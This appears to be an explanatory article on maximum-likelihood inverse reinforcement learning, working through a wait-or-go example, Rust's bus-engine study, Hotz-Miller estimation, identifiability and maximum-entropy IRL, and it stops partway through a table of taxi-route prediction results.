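# Maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning: inferring reward functions from demonstrations, and what its guarantees cover

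## Background: how a likelihood connects behaviour to a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from records of behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation, or to each action in each situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward over time, whereas IRL starts with observed behaviour and searches for the reward function that would explain it. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, mentions labour economists who watch workers choose between job offers, health economists who study physicians' treatment decisions, and engineers who record expert drivers, all of whom have a log of decisions but never observe the reward.

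Each recorded sequence of states and actions is a demonstration, and whoever produced it is the demonstrator. (Papers usually say "expert", which suggests a skill that many demonstrators lack.) Someone who only wants to copy the demonstrator can skip the reward and fit the actions by supervised learning, which is called behavioural cloning. The reward becomes useful when circumstances change. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) points out that an accurate reward estimate lets a researcher predict behaviour in an environment that works differently, or train a system on a new task. For example, a good estimate of what a driver cares about might help predict the driver's route after a bridge closes, when a table of the turns the driver took on each street is little help.

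Maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning (ML-IRL) selects the reward function under which the demonstrations would have been most probable. This requires a model of the demonstrator that assigns a probability to every action, and most of the mathematics below builds that model. The method also raises four questions that are easy to confuse: whether the computation converges, how many demonstrations are enough, whether even unlimited data could identify a single reward function, and whether the assumed model of the demonstrator is correct. A proof that answers one of these questions usually doesn't answer the other three.

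### States, actions, rewards and policies

The standard setting is a Markov decision process, which *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) defines as a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, a number below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 three steps from now counts as 0.9³ = 0.729. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

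An example with one state and two actions illustrates the whole argument. "Wait" gives a reward of 0 and changes nothing, so the agent faces the same choice at the next step. "Go" gives a reward of θ and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9, and θ is the one number an observer wants to infer.

Suppose first that the demonstrator maximises reward perfectly. If θ is positive, the best choice is to go at once, since waiting one step shrinks the payoff to 0.9θ. If θ is negative, the best choice is to wait for ever. The observer therefore learns only the sign of θ, because a payoff of 0.01 and a payoff of 100 produce the same record. Real people also often wait for a while and then go, but a record in which someone waits twice and then goes fits no value of θ except exactly zero, where all behaviours are equally good.

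### A demonstrator with some randomness

ML-IRL avoids both difficulties by assuming that the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. The bonus is the entropy of the policy, H = −Σₐ π(a | s) log π(a | s). With two actions, the entropy is 0 when one of them is certain and peaks at log 2 ≈ 0.693 when both are equally likely. A weight λ, called the temperature, sets how much the bonus counts.

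Gleave and Toyer describe the bonus as a way to treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes. The model then gives every action a positive probability, so it can accommodate any demonstration. In *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space*, Zeng, Hong and Garcia (2024) instead interpret the bonus as a penalty the demonstrator incurs for processing information, which grows as the policy departs from choosing uniformly at random. Both are interpretations of a convenient formula, not findings about how people choose.

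The policy that maximises reward plus bonus is the soft-optimal policy, and three equations describe it. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, write them with the temperature explicit:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/λ)

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and behaving soft-optimally afterwards. The next state is s′, and E averages over the states the action might lead to. The soft value V(s) is the value of being in state s before choosing an action, including all future bonuses.

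The exponentials follow from a short calculation. In a given state s, the demonstrator picks action probabilities qₐ that sum to 1 and maximise Σₐ qₐQ(s, a) + λH(q), where λ is the temperature. Setting the derivative with respect to each qₐ to zero gives Q(s, a) − λ log qₐ − λ − η = 0, where η is the multiplier that enforces the constraint, so qₐ is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ). Substituting this into the objective gives the soft value, λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/λ). Kang proves the result for temperature 1 and shows that the soft value lies between the largest Q and the largest Q plus the log of the number of actions, so it behaves like a smoothed maximum. As the temperature falls to zero, the smoothing disappears and the equations reduce to the ordinary ones of reinforcement learning.

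In the wait-or-go example at temperature 1, waiting is worth 0.9V and going is worth θ. For θ = 2 the soft value must satisfy

V = log(exp(0.9V) + exp(2)).

V appears on both sides of the equation, and no simple rearrangement isolates it. (Substituting x = exp(−0.1V) gives e²x¹⁰ + x = 1, a polynomial of the tenth degree.) Realistic problems have one such unknown for every state, and the unknowns depend on one another. In practice, iteration finds the solution. A guess for V goes into the right-hand side, the result becomes the next guess, and the process repeats. Starting from 0, the guesses run 2.13, 2.65, 2.90, 3.05, 3.13, reach 3.26 at the tenth round and settle at about 3.28. The k-th guess is also the soft value for a demonstrator with only k decisions left.

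Iteration works for any γ below 1. If two guesses for V differ by at most Δ in every state, the corresponding Q values differ by at most γΔ. The log of a sum of exponentials cannot widen that gap, because adding a constant to all its inputs adds the same constant to its output. Each round therefore multiplies the error by γ or less, so there is exactly one solution and the guesses converge to it geometrically. Kang gives the full proof, as do Zeng and colleagues. In the example, the worst-case bound on the error after ten rounds is 1.15, much larger than the actual error of 0.016.

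With V ≈ 3.275, "go" has probability exp(2 − 3.275) ≈ 0.279, and "wait" has the remaining 0.721.

Someone who stands to gain 2 by going still waits nearly three times in four, partly because going ends the episode and, with it, the randomness bonuses. Expected discounted reward makes up only 1.59 of the soft value, and the bonuses make up the other 1.69. Even at θ = 0, when neither action gives any reward, "go" has probability 0.165 rather than one half.

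This depends on a convention. If the randomness term is a penalty for departing from fifty-fifty, and the penalty also stops when the episode ends, then an indifferent demonstrator does go half the time, and one who goes with probability 0.279 must have a θ of about −4.2. Behaviour that implies a prize under one convention can therefore imply a punishment under the other. The convention needs to be stated for problems that end. In problems that never end, which Zeng, Hong and Garcia treat, the two conventions differ only by a constant and lead to the same policy.

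Lower temperatures make the behaviour less random. With θ = 2, the probability of "go" is 0.39 at temperature 0.5 and 0.87 at temperature 0.1. The policy depends only on the ratio θ/λ, so doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the temperature, and the two cannot be distinguished from any amount of behaviour. Many papers set λ = 1, which amounts to choosing a unit for reward. The formulas from here on also use λ = 1.

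### The bilevel problem

Now let r(s, a; θ) be any reward function with adjustable parameters θ, which might be a single number or all the weights of a neural network. In Zeng and colleagues' formulation, ML-IRL is the problem

maximise over θ:  L(θ) = E_demo[Σₜ γᵗ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)]

where π_θ is the policy π that maximises  E_π[Σₜ γᵗ (r(sₜ, aₜ; θ) + H(π(· | sₜ)))].

E_demo averages over the sequences that the demonstrator produces, and E_π over the sequences that policy π would produce. The full likelihood of a demonstration also contains the transition probabilities, but these do not depend on θ, so they do not affect which θ maximises the likelihood.

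This is a bilevel problem, meaning an optimisation problem with another one inside it. The outer problem fits the reward to the data, and the inner problem finds the soft-optimal policy for a given reward. Every change to θ requires solving the inner problem again to compute the probability of the demonstrations. In the example this takes a few dozen rounds of arithmetic, but for a robot with many joints it can take a complete run of reinforcement learning. Much of the later work on the subject is about avoiding this computation.

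The inner problem has exactly one solution for each θ, so L(θ) is well defined. However, Belomestny and colleagues stress that many reward functions can share the same soft-optimal policy, so a policy does not determine a unique reward function.

The factor γᵗ makes L an unusual likelihood, and Gleave and Toyer call the underlying quantity a "discounted likelihood". When γ is below 1, the factor raises the probability of each later action to a smaller power, so the results no longer sum to 1 over all possible sequences. If the demonstrator follows the soft-optimal policy for some θ⋆, then θ⋆ is still a maximiser of L in expectation. This is because the expected difference L(θ⋆) − L(θ) is a discounted sum, over the states the demonstrator visits, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true policy and the model's policy. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and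 is never negative.

Discounting changes the estimate when the record is small. For the single demonstration "wait, wait, go", ordinary maximum likelihood estimates the probability of "go" as 1/3, which corresponds to θ ≈ 2.96. The discounted version weights the three actions by 1, 0.9 and 0.81, so its estimate is 0.81/2.71 ≈ 0.299, which corresponds to θ ≈ 2.34.

### Rewriting the likelihood

The objective L has a second form that is much easier to work with. To reach it, start with the log-probability of one action. By the exponential form of the policy,

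log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) = Q_θ(sₜ, aₜ) − V_θ(sₜ).

By the definition of Q, this equals

r(sₜ, aₜ; θ) + γ E[V_θ(sₜ₊₁)] − V_θ(sₜ).

Now multiply by γᵗ, add up over all time steps, and average over the demonstrator's behaviour. The demonstrator lives in the same environment as the model, so the demonstrator's next states follow the very transition probabilities that the inner expectation uses. The average of E[V_θ(sₜ₊₁)] is therefore just the average soft value of the state that comes next. The value terms then form the chain

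γV_θ(s₁) − V_θ(s₀) + γ²V_θ(s₂) − γV_θ(s₁) + γ³V_θ(s₃) − γ²V_θ(s₂) + …

in which everything cancels except −V_θ(s₀). (With bounded rewards the far end of the chain vanishes, because γᵗ shrinks to zero.) What remains is

L(θ) = E_demo[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ)] − E[V_θ(s₀)].

The expected discounted log-likelihood, L(θ), equals the reward the demonstrator earns minus the soft value at the start. A candidate reward function therefore scores well if the demonstrator earns a lot under it compared with the most that any policy could earn, including entropy bonuses. A function that assigns high reward to everything gains no advantage, because it raises the soft value along with the demonstrator's reward. At a temperature λ other than 1, the same identity holds with λL(θ) in place of L(θ).

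We can check this on the example by calculating the log-likelihood in two ways. Suppose the demonstrator has θ = 2. The reward arrives once, on going, so the expected discounted reward is θ times the discounted frequency of "go", which is the average of 0.9 raised to the number of waits. If the probability of going at each step is p, this frequency is p/(1 − 0.9(1 − p)), which is 0.795 for p = 0.279. Hence L(θ) = 0.795θ − V_θ, and at θ = 2 this is 1.590 − 3.275, or about −1.69. The log-likelihood can also be calculated directly by weighting each action's log-probability by its discounted frequency, which is 2.051 for "wait". This gives 0.795 × log 0.279 + 2.051 × log 0.721 = −1.014 − 0.672, also about −1.69.

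One step in the derivation needs care with real data. Averaged over everything the demonstrator might do, the next states match the transition probabilities. In a finite record they may not: ten recorded mornings can easily include seven on which the bus came, when the true chance was one half. Gleave and Toyer note that the cancellation is then only approximate. Zeng, Hong and Garcia write the discrepancy out as a separate error term, drop it, and maximise what is left:

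average discounted reward of the demonstrations − E[V_θ(s₀)].

This is the surrogate objective. They argue that it tracks L more closely than the likelihood of the recorded actions does, provided the transition probabilities are known or a simulator can sample from them.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows when the surrogate agrees with the likelihood of the recorded actions. The two coincide in expectation, up to the factor λ. On finite data, they are guaranteed to agree if the transitions are deterministic, but a correction term remains if the transitions are random. The paper also shows that the surrogate leads to a convex problem over reward functions, so any local optimum is global, while the likelihood of the recorded actions is not convex in general. Wait-or-go is deterministic, so the record "wait, wait, go" gives 0.81θ − V_θ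 under either objective.

### The gradient

To improve a guess for θ, an algorithm needs the gradient of L, the direction in which L rises fastest. The first term is easy, since only the reward depends on θ. For the second, differentiating the log of the sum of exponentials gives

∇V_θ(s) = Σₐ π_θ(a | s) ∇Q_θ(s, a), with ∇Q_θ(s, a) = ∇r(s, a; θ) + γ E[∇V_θ(s′)].

The gradient of the value today is thus the expected gradient of today's reward plus γ times the expected gradient of the value tomorrow. Substituting this formula into itself again and again turns ∇V_θ(s₀) into a discounted sum of reward gradients along sequences drawn from the model's own policy. (A reader who follows the proof in Zeng and colleagues' appendix should know that one line omits the factor γᵗ. Their final formula has it.) The result is

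∇L(θ) = E_demo[Σₜ γᵗ ∇r(sₜ, aₜ; θ)] − E_θ[Σₜ γᵗ ∇r(sₜ, aₜ; θ)],

where E_θ averages over sequences from the soft-optimal policy π_θ.

No derivative of the policy appears in this formula, although the policy changes with θ. The policy is already the best one for the current θ, so a small adjustment to it has no first-order effect on the value. This makes the gradient much easier to estimate in practice, because an algorithm can use two sets of sequences, one recorded from the demonstrator and one simulated with the current policy, without differentiating through the planning step. The surrogate objective has the same gradient, except that the average over the recorded demonstrations replaces E_demo.

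In wait-or-go the reward gradient is 1 for "go" and 0 for "wait", so the gradient of L is the demonstrator's discounted frequency of going minus the model's. Suppose the demonstrator has θ = 2 and the observer's first guess is θ = 0. The demonstrator's frequency is 0.795 and the model's is 0.664. The gradient is about +0.13, which means that the guess should go up. A guess of 4 overshoots, and there the gradient is negative:

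| Guess for θ | Soft value | Probability of "go" | Model's discounted frequency of "go" | Gradient | L(θ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80 | 0.165 | 0.664 | +0.131 | −1.80 |
| 2 | 3.28 | 0.279 | 0.795 | 0 | −1.69 |
| 4 | 4.94 | 0.390 | 0.865 | −0.070 | −1.76 |

Gradient ascent stops at a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. When the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features with weights θ, any stationary point is a global maximum of the likelihood, and maximising the likelihood is the Lagrangian dual of a maximum entropy problem. When the reward function is a neural network, a stationary point may not be a global maximum.

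In practice the observer has only a few records, not the true frequency of 0.795. If the only record is "wait, wait, go", the demonstrator's term in the gradient is 0.81, and gradient ascent converges to θ ≈ 2.34. If the only record is an immediate "go", that term is 1, which no finite θ can match, so the estimate grows without limit. A finite-time guarantee bounds how far an algorithm is from a solution after a given number of iterations. In the first example, it would tell us how soon gradient ascent gets close to 2.34. How far an estimate such as 2.34 is likely to be from the demonstrator's actual θ of 2 is the subject of a finite-sample guarantee, which bounds the estimation error after a given number of demonstrations.

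## 1987–2002: economists estimate utilities from sequences of choices

Economists were already fitting reward functions by nested optimisation in the 1980s. They call the reward a utility, the policy a set of conditional choice probabilities, and the approach dynamic discrete choice. In the standard example, *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) tried to infer how costly an ageing engine seemed to Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the Madison Metropolitan Bus Company in Wisconsin.

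### One manager and 104 buses

Each month, Zurcher either kept each bus's engine going with routine maintenance or replaced it with a rebuilt one. Rust obtained the records of 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985 and fitted the model to the 104 newest. Those buses provided 8,156 monthly observations but only 60 replacements.

The state x in Rust's model is the mileage since the last engine replacement, divided into 90 intervals of 5,000 miles. Replacing the engine costs a fixed amount RC and resets the mileage to zero. Keeping it incurs an operating cost c(x), which includes the goodwill lost when a bus breaks down. In the simplest version c(x) is a straight line, so there are two unknown numbers, RC and the slope. Rust set the monthly discount factor at 0.9999.

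If only mileage mattered, the best rule would be to replace an engine once it reached a certain mileage. But the records show replacements at anywhere between 82,400 and 387,300 miles. Researchers commonly handled such variation by adding an error term to the decision rule. Rust thought this was inconsistent, because it assumes that the decision-maker is optimal but departs from the optimum at random. He instead assumed that Zurcher knew things the researcher didn't. In his model, each option has its own monthly shock ε, seen only by Zurcher, that raises or lowers its value. For example, a failed component might make keeping the engine less attractive, while a lack of free service bays might do the same for replacing it. Zurcher always chooses the option with the highest value, but his choices look random to a researcher who can't see the shocks.

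### Why private shocks give a soft-optimal policy

Rust gave the shocks a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. When its mean is zero, the probability that a shock falls below x is exp(−exp(−x − κ)), where κ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. In state s the decision-maker sees the shocks and takes the action with the largest total, Q(s, a) + ε(a). If the shocks are independent, the probability that every total falls below some number m is the product

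Πₐ exp(−exp(Q(s, a) − m − κ)) = exp(−exp(V(s) − m − κ)), where V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a).

This is again a Gumbel distribution, shifted so that its mean is V(s). The expected value of the best option is therefore the soft value at temperature 1, and Q satisfies the same equation as with the entropy bonus.

For the choice probabilities, consider the chance density that action a wins with a total of exactly m. It is the density of that action's own shock multiplied by the probability that every other total is lower, and it simplifies to exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)) times the density of the largest total at m. The first factor doesn't depend on m, so integrating over m gives

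π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

This is the soft-optimal policy. Zeng et al. (2024) use this equivalence to treat Rust's problem and entropy-regularised IRL as one estimation problem.

The calculation also gives the entropy bonus a second meaning, as the chosen action's shock averaged over all choices. The winning total has mean V(s) whichever action wins, so the average shock when action a is chosen is V(s) − Q(s, a), or −log π(a | s), which is larger for rarer choices. Averaging this over actions gives the entropy. In wait-or-go with θ = 2, the average shock is 1.28 for someone who goes and 0.33 for someone who waits. Gleave and Toyer treat unlikely actions as mistakes, while in Rust's model they are correct decisions based on information the observer can't see. Both accounts assign the same probability to every record, so we can't distinguish them from choices alone.

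### The nested fixed point algorithm

Rust's algorithm solves the bilevel problem directly:

1. Estimate from the odometers how mileage grows. In a typical month a bus from the 1975 group stayed in its interval with probability 0.39, moved up one with probability 0.60 and moved up two with probability 0.01.
2. Guess RC and the slope of the operating cost.
3. Solve the soft value equations for all 90 mileage states. This is the inner fixed point.
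4. Compute the log-likelihood of the recorded decisions and its gradient, move the guess uphill, and return to step 3 until the likelihood stops rising.
5. Starting from these values, re-estimate the costs and mileage probabilities together. (In Rust's data this changed almost nothing.)

The repeated substitution of the previous section is too slow for step 3. With γ = 0.9999, the worst-case error bound takes about 23,000 rounds to shrink by a factor of ten. Rust therefore switched to Newton–Kantorovich iteration to finish, which replaces the equations with their linear approximation at the current guess and solves the linear system exactly. In wait-or-go, let T(V) = log(exp(0.9V) + exp(2)) be the right-hand side of the value equation. Newton's next guess is V + (T(V) − V)/(1 − T′(V)), and starting from 0 the guesses are 2.38, 3.13, 3.270 and 3.275. These four rounds get closer to the solution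 than ten rounds of substitution did. The same linear system also gives the derivatives of V needed for the gradient in step 4.

On an IBM PC, solving the 90 equations took about a minute, and evaluating the likelihood once on a larger set of 16,000 bus-months took about four minutes. The computer can always solve the inner problem, but the outer search is not guaranteed to succeed. When Rust tried a power law for the operating cost, the search did not converge, and the exponent kept moving towards zero while the coefficient grew towards infinity.

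### What Rust inferred

The estimates are in units of the shocks, whose variance Rust had to fix arbitrarily. The estimated replacement cost for the newer buses was 11.73, with a standard error of 2.60. The company's actual cost was $9,499, so one unit is worth about $810. On that scale, Zurcher behaved as if monthly operating costs for these buses rose by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles (Rust's figure; the printed estimates multiply out to $3.91). For the 1975 buses, the increase was only $1.70. This difference would explain why Zurcher replaced engines on the newer buses 57,600 miles earlier on average, although each replacement cost about a quarter more.

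The records gave much less information about the shape of the cost curve. Straight-line, square-root, quadratic and cubic costs all passed Rust's statistical test, yet they imply very different behaviour at high mileage. With the quadratic, the monthly chance of replacement falls after 350,000 miles, and with the cubic it climbs steeply after 300,000. Rust showed the replacement curves to Zurcher, who picked the ones that level off at 7 or 8 per cent, but few later users of these methods could ask the demonstrator to choose.

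Rust also tested whether Zurcher looked ahead at all, by comparing γ = 0.9999 with γ = 0. With straight-line costs the forward-looking model did better, with a p-value of about 0.00035 for all the buses together (Rust's table has 0.0035, a misprint) and 0.053 for the 1975 group. A later replication, *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, corrected discrepancies in how the data had been processed and obtained essentially the same p-values. But the result depends on the straight line:

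| Operating cost | Log-likelihood of decisions, γ = 0.9999 | Log-likelihood of decisions, γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −300.3 | −306.6 |
| Cubic | −296.5 | −296.4 |
| Any function of mileage | −261.6 | −261.6 |

If the cost function can take any shape, a model in which the manager ignores the future fits the decisions exactly as well as one in which the manager plans for decades. Rust acknowledged in a footnote that the discount factor cannot be inferred without prior assumptions about utility.

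There was also evidence against the model of Zurcher. Rust assumed that, given the mileage, each month's shocks are independent of the last month's, and called this a strong assumption. If it holds, last month's decision should not help to predict this month's. The data for the 1975 buses were consistent with this, but the data for the newer buses and the pooled sample were not, perhaps because some buses were persistently worse than others.

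### Hotz and Miller's shortcut

Solving the inner problem at every guess limited economists to small models. Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, avoided it by reversing the order of the calculation. People who choose well have already solved their own decision problem, so their choice frequencies carry information about its solution. Hotz and Miller proved that the map from differences in value to choice probabilities is invertible. With Gumbel shocks the inverse is very simple:

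Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = log π(a | s) − log π(b | s).

Their estimator first estimates the choice and transition probabilities from observed frequencies. It then expresses future values in terms of those probabilities and finds the utility parameters that best match the observed choices, without solving for an optimal policy.

They applied their method to contraception among white married couples in a 1975 American survey, who chose between no method, a temporary method and sterilisation. The state included the couple's whole history of births, so solving the full problem repeatedly would have taken too much computation. Sterilisation made estimation easier because it is irreversible and ends the sequence of decisions. When an action ends the problem, its value involves no further choices, and valuing the alternatives requires only the choice probabilities one period ahead.

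"Go" plays the same role in wait-or-go. Let p be the probability of "go". The policy formula applied to each action gives

V = θ − log p  and  V = γV − log(1 − p).

The second equation gives V = −log(1 − p)/(1 − γ), and substituting this into the first gives

θ = log p − log(1 − p)/(1 − γ).

This formula avoids the tenth-degree polynomial. For p = 0.279 and γ = 0.9, it gives θ ≈ 2. For the record "wait, wait, go", where the frequency is 1/3, it gives 2.96, the same as ordinary maximum likelihood. The two methods agree here because one parameter corresponds to one probability. The estimate is sensitive to the observed frequency. If someone goes on 5 of 20 occasions, the estimate is 1.49, and if they go on 6, it is 2.36.

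The two methods give different results when there are many states. Rust's likelihood uses all 8,156 observations to estimate two cost parameters, which then determine the probability of replacement at every mileage. A two-step method that uses raw frequencies has to estimate a separate probability for each mileage interval. Nobody in Rust's sample replaced an engine before 121,300 miles, so the frequency of "replace" is zero in each of the first 24 intervals, and its logarithm is minus infinity. At the highest mileages there are so few buses that a single engine can determine whether the frequency is 0 or 1.

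Hotz and Miller warned about empty and sparse cells and proposed smoothing the frequencies across similar histories. They proved that suitable versions of the estimator are consistent and that the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. These results apply to very large samples. Two-step estimators with error bounds for a given number of demonstrations came only in the 2020s. On finite data, errors from the first step pass through a logarithm and do not average out. Zeng and colleagues expect the resulting bias to be substantial when the state has many dimensions, since most states then appear rarely or never. Sequential estimators reduce this bias by alternating between the two steps, but this brings back much of the computation that the two-step method avoided.

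### Utilities that no amount of data can fix

So far "wait" has had a reward of 0 by assumption. Suppose its reward is an unknown number w. The same two equations now give

θ = log p + (w − log(1 − p))/(1 − γ),

so with p = 0.279 and γ = 0.9, θ = 2 + 10w. Every value of w has a θ that fits the behaviour perfectly. The person may gain 2 by going and not mind waiting, or may gain nothing by going and dislike each wait by 0.2. More records would give a more accurate p and would leave this ambiguity untouched.

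In a 1994 handbook chapter, Rust stated the general result that utilities in these models are not identifiable without further assumptions. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, determined exactly which assumptions are needed for two periods and finitely many states, and noted that the argument extends to any finite number of periods. The analyst must supply the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and both the current utility and the future value of one reference action in every state. Under any such assumptions, exactly one set of utilities for the other actions fits the choice probabilities, but different assumptions lead to different utilities that fit equally well.

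An analyst who fixes only the discount factor and the shock distribution can still recover the gain from taking some action now and the reference action next, compared with taking the reference action both times, and behaving optimally from then on in both cases. In wait-or-go, with "go" as the reference action, this gain is w + 0.9θ − θ, or w − 0.1θ, which equals −0.2 for every pair of w and θ that fits the behaviour. The analyst can therefore infer that delaying by one step lowers total discounted utility by 0.2, but not whether the loss comes from disliking the wait or from discounting the prize.

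The ambiguity remains even if one action ends the problem. It also remains when the final date is known, unless the analyst also fixes the reference action's utility in every period. An exclusion restriction can identify the discount factor by assuming that the gain just described is equal in two states whose futures differ. Any difference in behaviour between those states then reflects how much the future counts. Hidden differences between people add to the ambiguity. Magnac and Thesmar show that if the population contains two types that the researcher cannot distinguish, the behaviour of one type can be almost arbitrary.

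Economists make assumptions about what they cannot estimate. They usually fix the discount factor, assume the shocks are Gumbel, and set the utility of one action to zero in every state. An action whose reward is assumed known in every state is called an anchor action. Rust's model uses a weaker version of this assumption, in which replacing an engine costs the same at any mileage and c(0) is set to zero. Chou (2016) warns that normalising one action's utility can severely bias predictions about a new policy. The table below illustrates this with the wait-or-go problem. Every row gives the same probability of going, 0.279, in the original problem. The last column gives the probability of going if a deadline makes the next decision the final one.

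| Assumed γ | Reward for "wait" | Reward for "go" | Probability of "go" at a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.95 | 0.28 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 31.5 | almost 1 |

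## 2000–2010: inverse reinforcement learning and the maximum entropy model

Computer scientists encountered the same ambiguity in a different setting. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) considered a demonstrator who makes no mistakes and has no private shocks, and looked for all the reward functions under which the observed policy is optimal.

The answer is a set of linear inequalities. Suppose that the reward depends only on the state, so that it is a vector R with one entry per state, and relabel the actions so that the demonstrator always takes action 1. Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action 1 and Pₐ the matrix under some other action a. The value of following the demonstrator's policy satisfies V = R + γP₁V, which gives V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R. Today's reward is the same whatever the demonstrator does, so action 1 is optimal exactly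 when it leads to states that are at least as valuable on average, P₁V ≥ PₐV. The condition is therefore

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

R = 0 satisfies the optimality condition because both sides are then zero. Every policy is optimal under this reward, including the observed one. The same is true of any constant reward, since all policies then have equal value.

Ng and Russell chose among the solutions with a heuristic that favoured rewards under which departing from the demonstrator's action for one step would lose the most value, summed over states. They capped each reward and penalised the rewards' total size. A linear program can find the best reward by this criterion, but the cap and the penalty largely determine the estimate. In the wait-or-go problem, if the demonstrator goes at once, waiting one step first would have reduced the value by θ − 0.9θ = 0.1θ, so the heuristic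 maximises 0.1θ minus the penalty. If the penalty is less than 0.1 per unit of reward, the estimate of θ is whatever cap the analyst chose, and if it is more than 0.1, the estimate is zero.

### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave up on finding the right reward and asked only for a policy that performs as well as the demonstrator. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum w·φ(s) of k known features, each between 0 and 1. For a driver, the features might record which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit something. The expected discounted reward of a policy π is then w·μ(π), where

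μ(π) = E_π[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ)]

is the vector of the policy's feature expectations. If a policy's feature expectations are within ε of the demonstrator's, its total reward is within ε of the demonstrator's too, for every w whose entries have absolute values summing to at most 1. The true weights can stay unknown.

Their algorithm builds a collection of policies. In each round it finds the weight vector, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then computes the optimal policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. When the margin falls to ε, some mixture of the collected policies matches the demonstrator's features to within ε. To follow a mixture, the agent picks one policy at random at the start and keeps to it.

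In wait-or-go the only feature is "go", and the demonstrator with θ = 2 has a discounted frequency of 0.795. If the collection of policies starts with "wait for ever", whose frequency is 0, a weight of +1 gives the widest margin. The optimal policy for that weight is to go at once, which has frequency 1. Once this policy is added, no weight puts the demonstrator ahead of both policies, so the algorithm stops with a weight of zero and a mixture that goes at once with probability 0.795 and otherwise waits for ever. For every θ this mixture earns exactly what the demonstrator earns, but the final reward is zero everywhere, and the mixture could never produce the record "wait, wait, go".

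Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds is at most of order k/((1 − γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1 − γ)ε)). They also proved a finite-sample guarantee, though for performance and not for the reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy comes within ε of the demonstrator if the number of demonstrations is at least

2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ).

If the true reward is not quite a weighted sum of the features, the extra loss is proportional to the largest discrepancy.

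The bound is very cautious. With 15 features, a tolerance of 5 per cent of the largest possible return and 95 per cent confidence, it requires about 77,000 demonstrations. In a simulated motorway with 15 features, Abbeel and Ng used a single two-minute drive for each of five driving styles. Judged by eye, the learned policies reproduced every style. In the style that aimed to hit as many cars as possible, the demonstrator was in collision 11.7 per cent of the time and the learned policy 13.3 per cent. The inferred weight on collisions was positive in that style and negative in the careful one, although the theorem does not guarantee anything about the weights. The motorway experiment had no true reward to score the policies against. On a simulated grid of 128 by 128 cells that did have a true reward, a few demonstrations were enough to approach the demonstrator's performance, while simply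 copying the demonstrator's actions required far more demonstrations.

### Maximum entropy over paths

Many policies can match the same features, as the mixture in wait-or-go illustrates. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose among them using a principle that the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957, which is to take the probability distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the known averages. Any other choice would build in preferences that the averages do not support.

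They applied this to whole paths. Let f_ζ be the feature counts added up along a path ζ. When transitions are deterministic, the distribution with the highest entropy among those that match the demonstrator's average counts is

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f_ζ)/Z(θ),

where Z(θ) adds up the exponentials over all possible paths. Paths with equal reward are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by e.

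Earlier probabilistic models made the probability of each action proportional to exp(Q*(s, a)), where Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. If three equally good routes lead from A to B and two of them share their first road, this action-based model splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the lone route gets one half and the other two get a quarter each. The path model gives each route a third, as does the soft-optimal policy, because the soft value of the shared road includes an extra log 2 for the choice between two routes ahead.

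Giving each route a probability of one third is not obviously right, because the path model's probabilities depend on how finely the map divides up the alternatives. If the two routes that share a road differ only in which side of a small square they pass, most drivers would probably count them as one, and the action-based model would be closer to the truth.

### Predicting taxi routes

Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered over 100,000 miles in twelve weeks. The road network had more than 300,000 road segments, which served as states, and 900,000 transitions between them. After removing trips that were too short, too circular or too noisy, they trained on a fifth of the remainder and tested on the other 7,403 trips. The reward had 22 features, covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn. All the models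 knew where each trip started and ended and had to predict the route:

| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log-probability of the actual route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by road speed | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based costs, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
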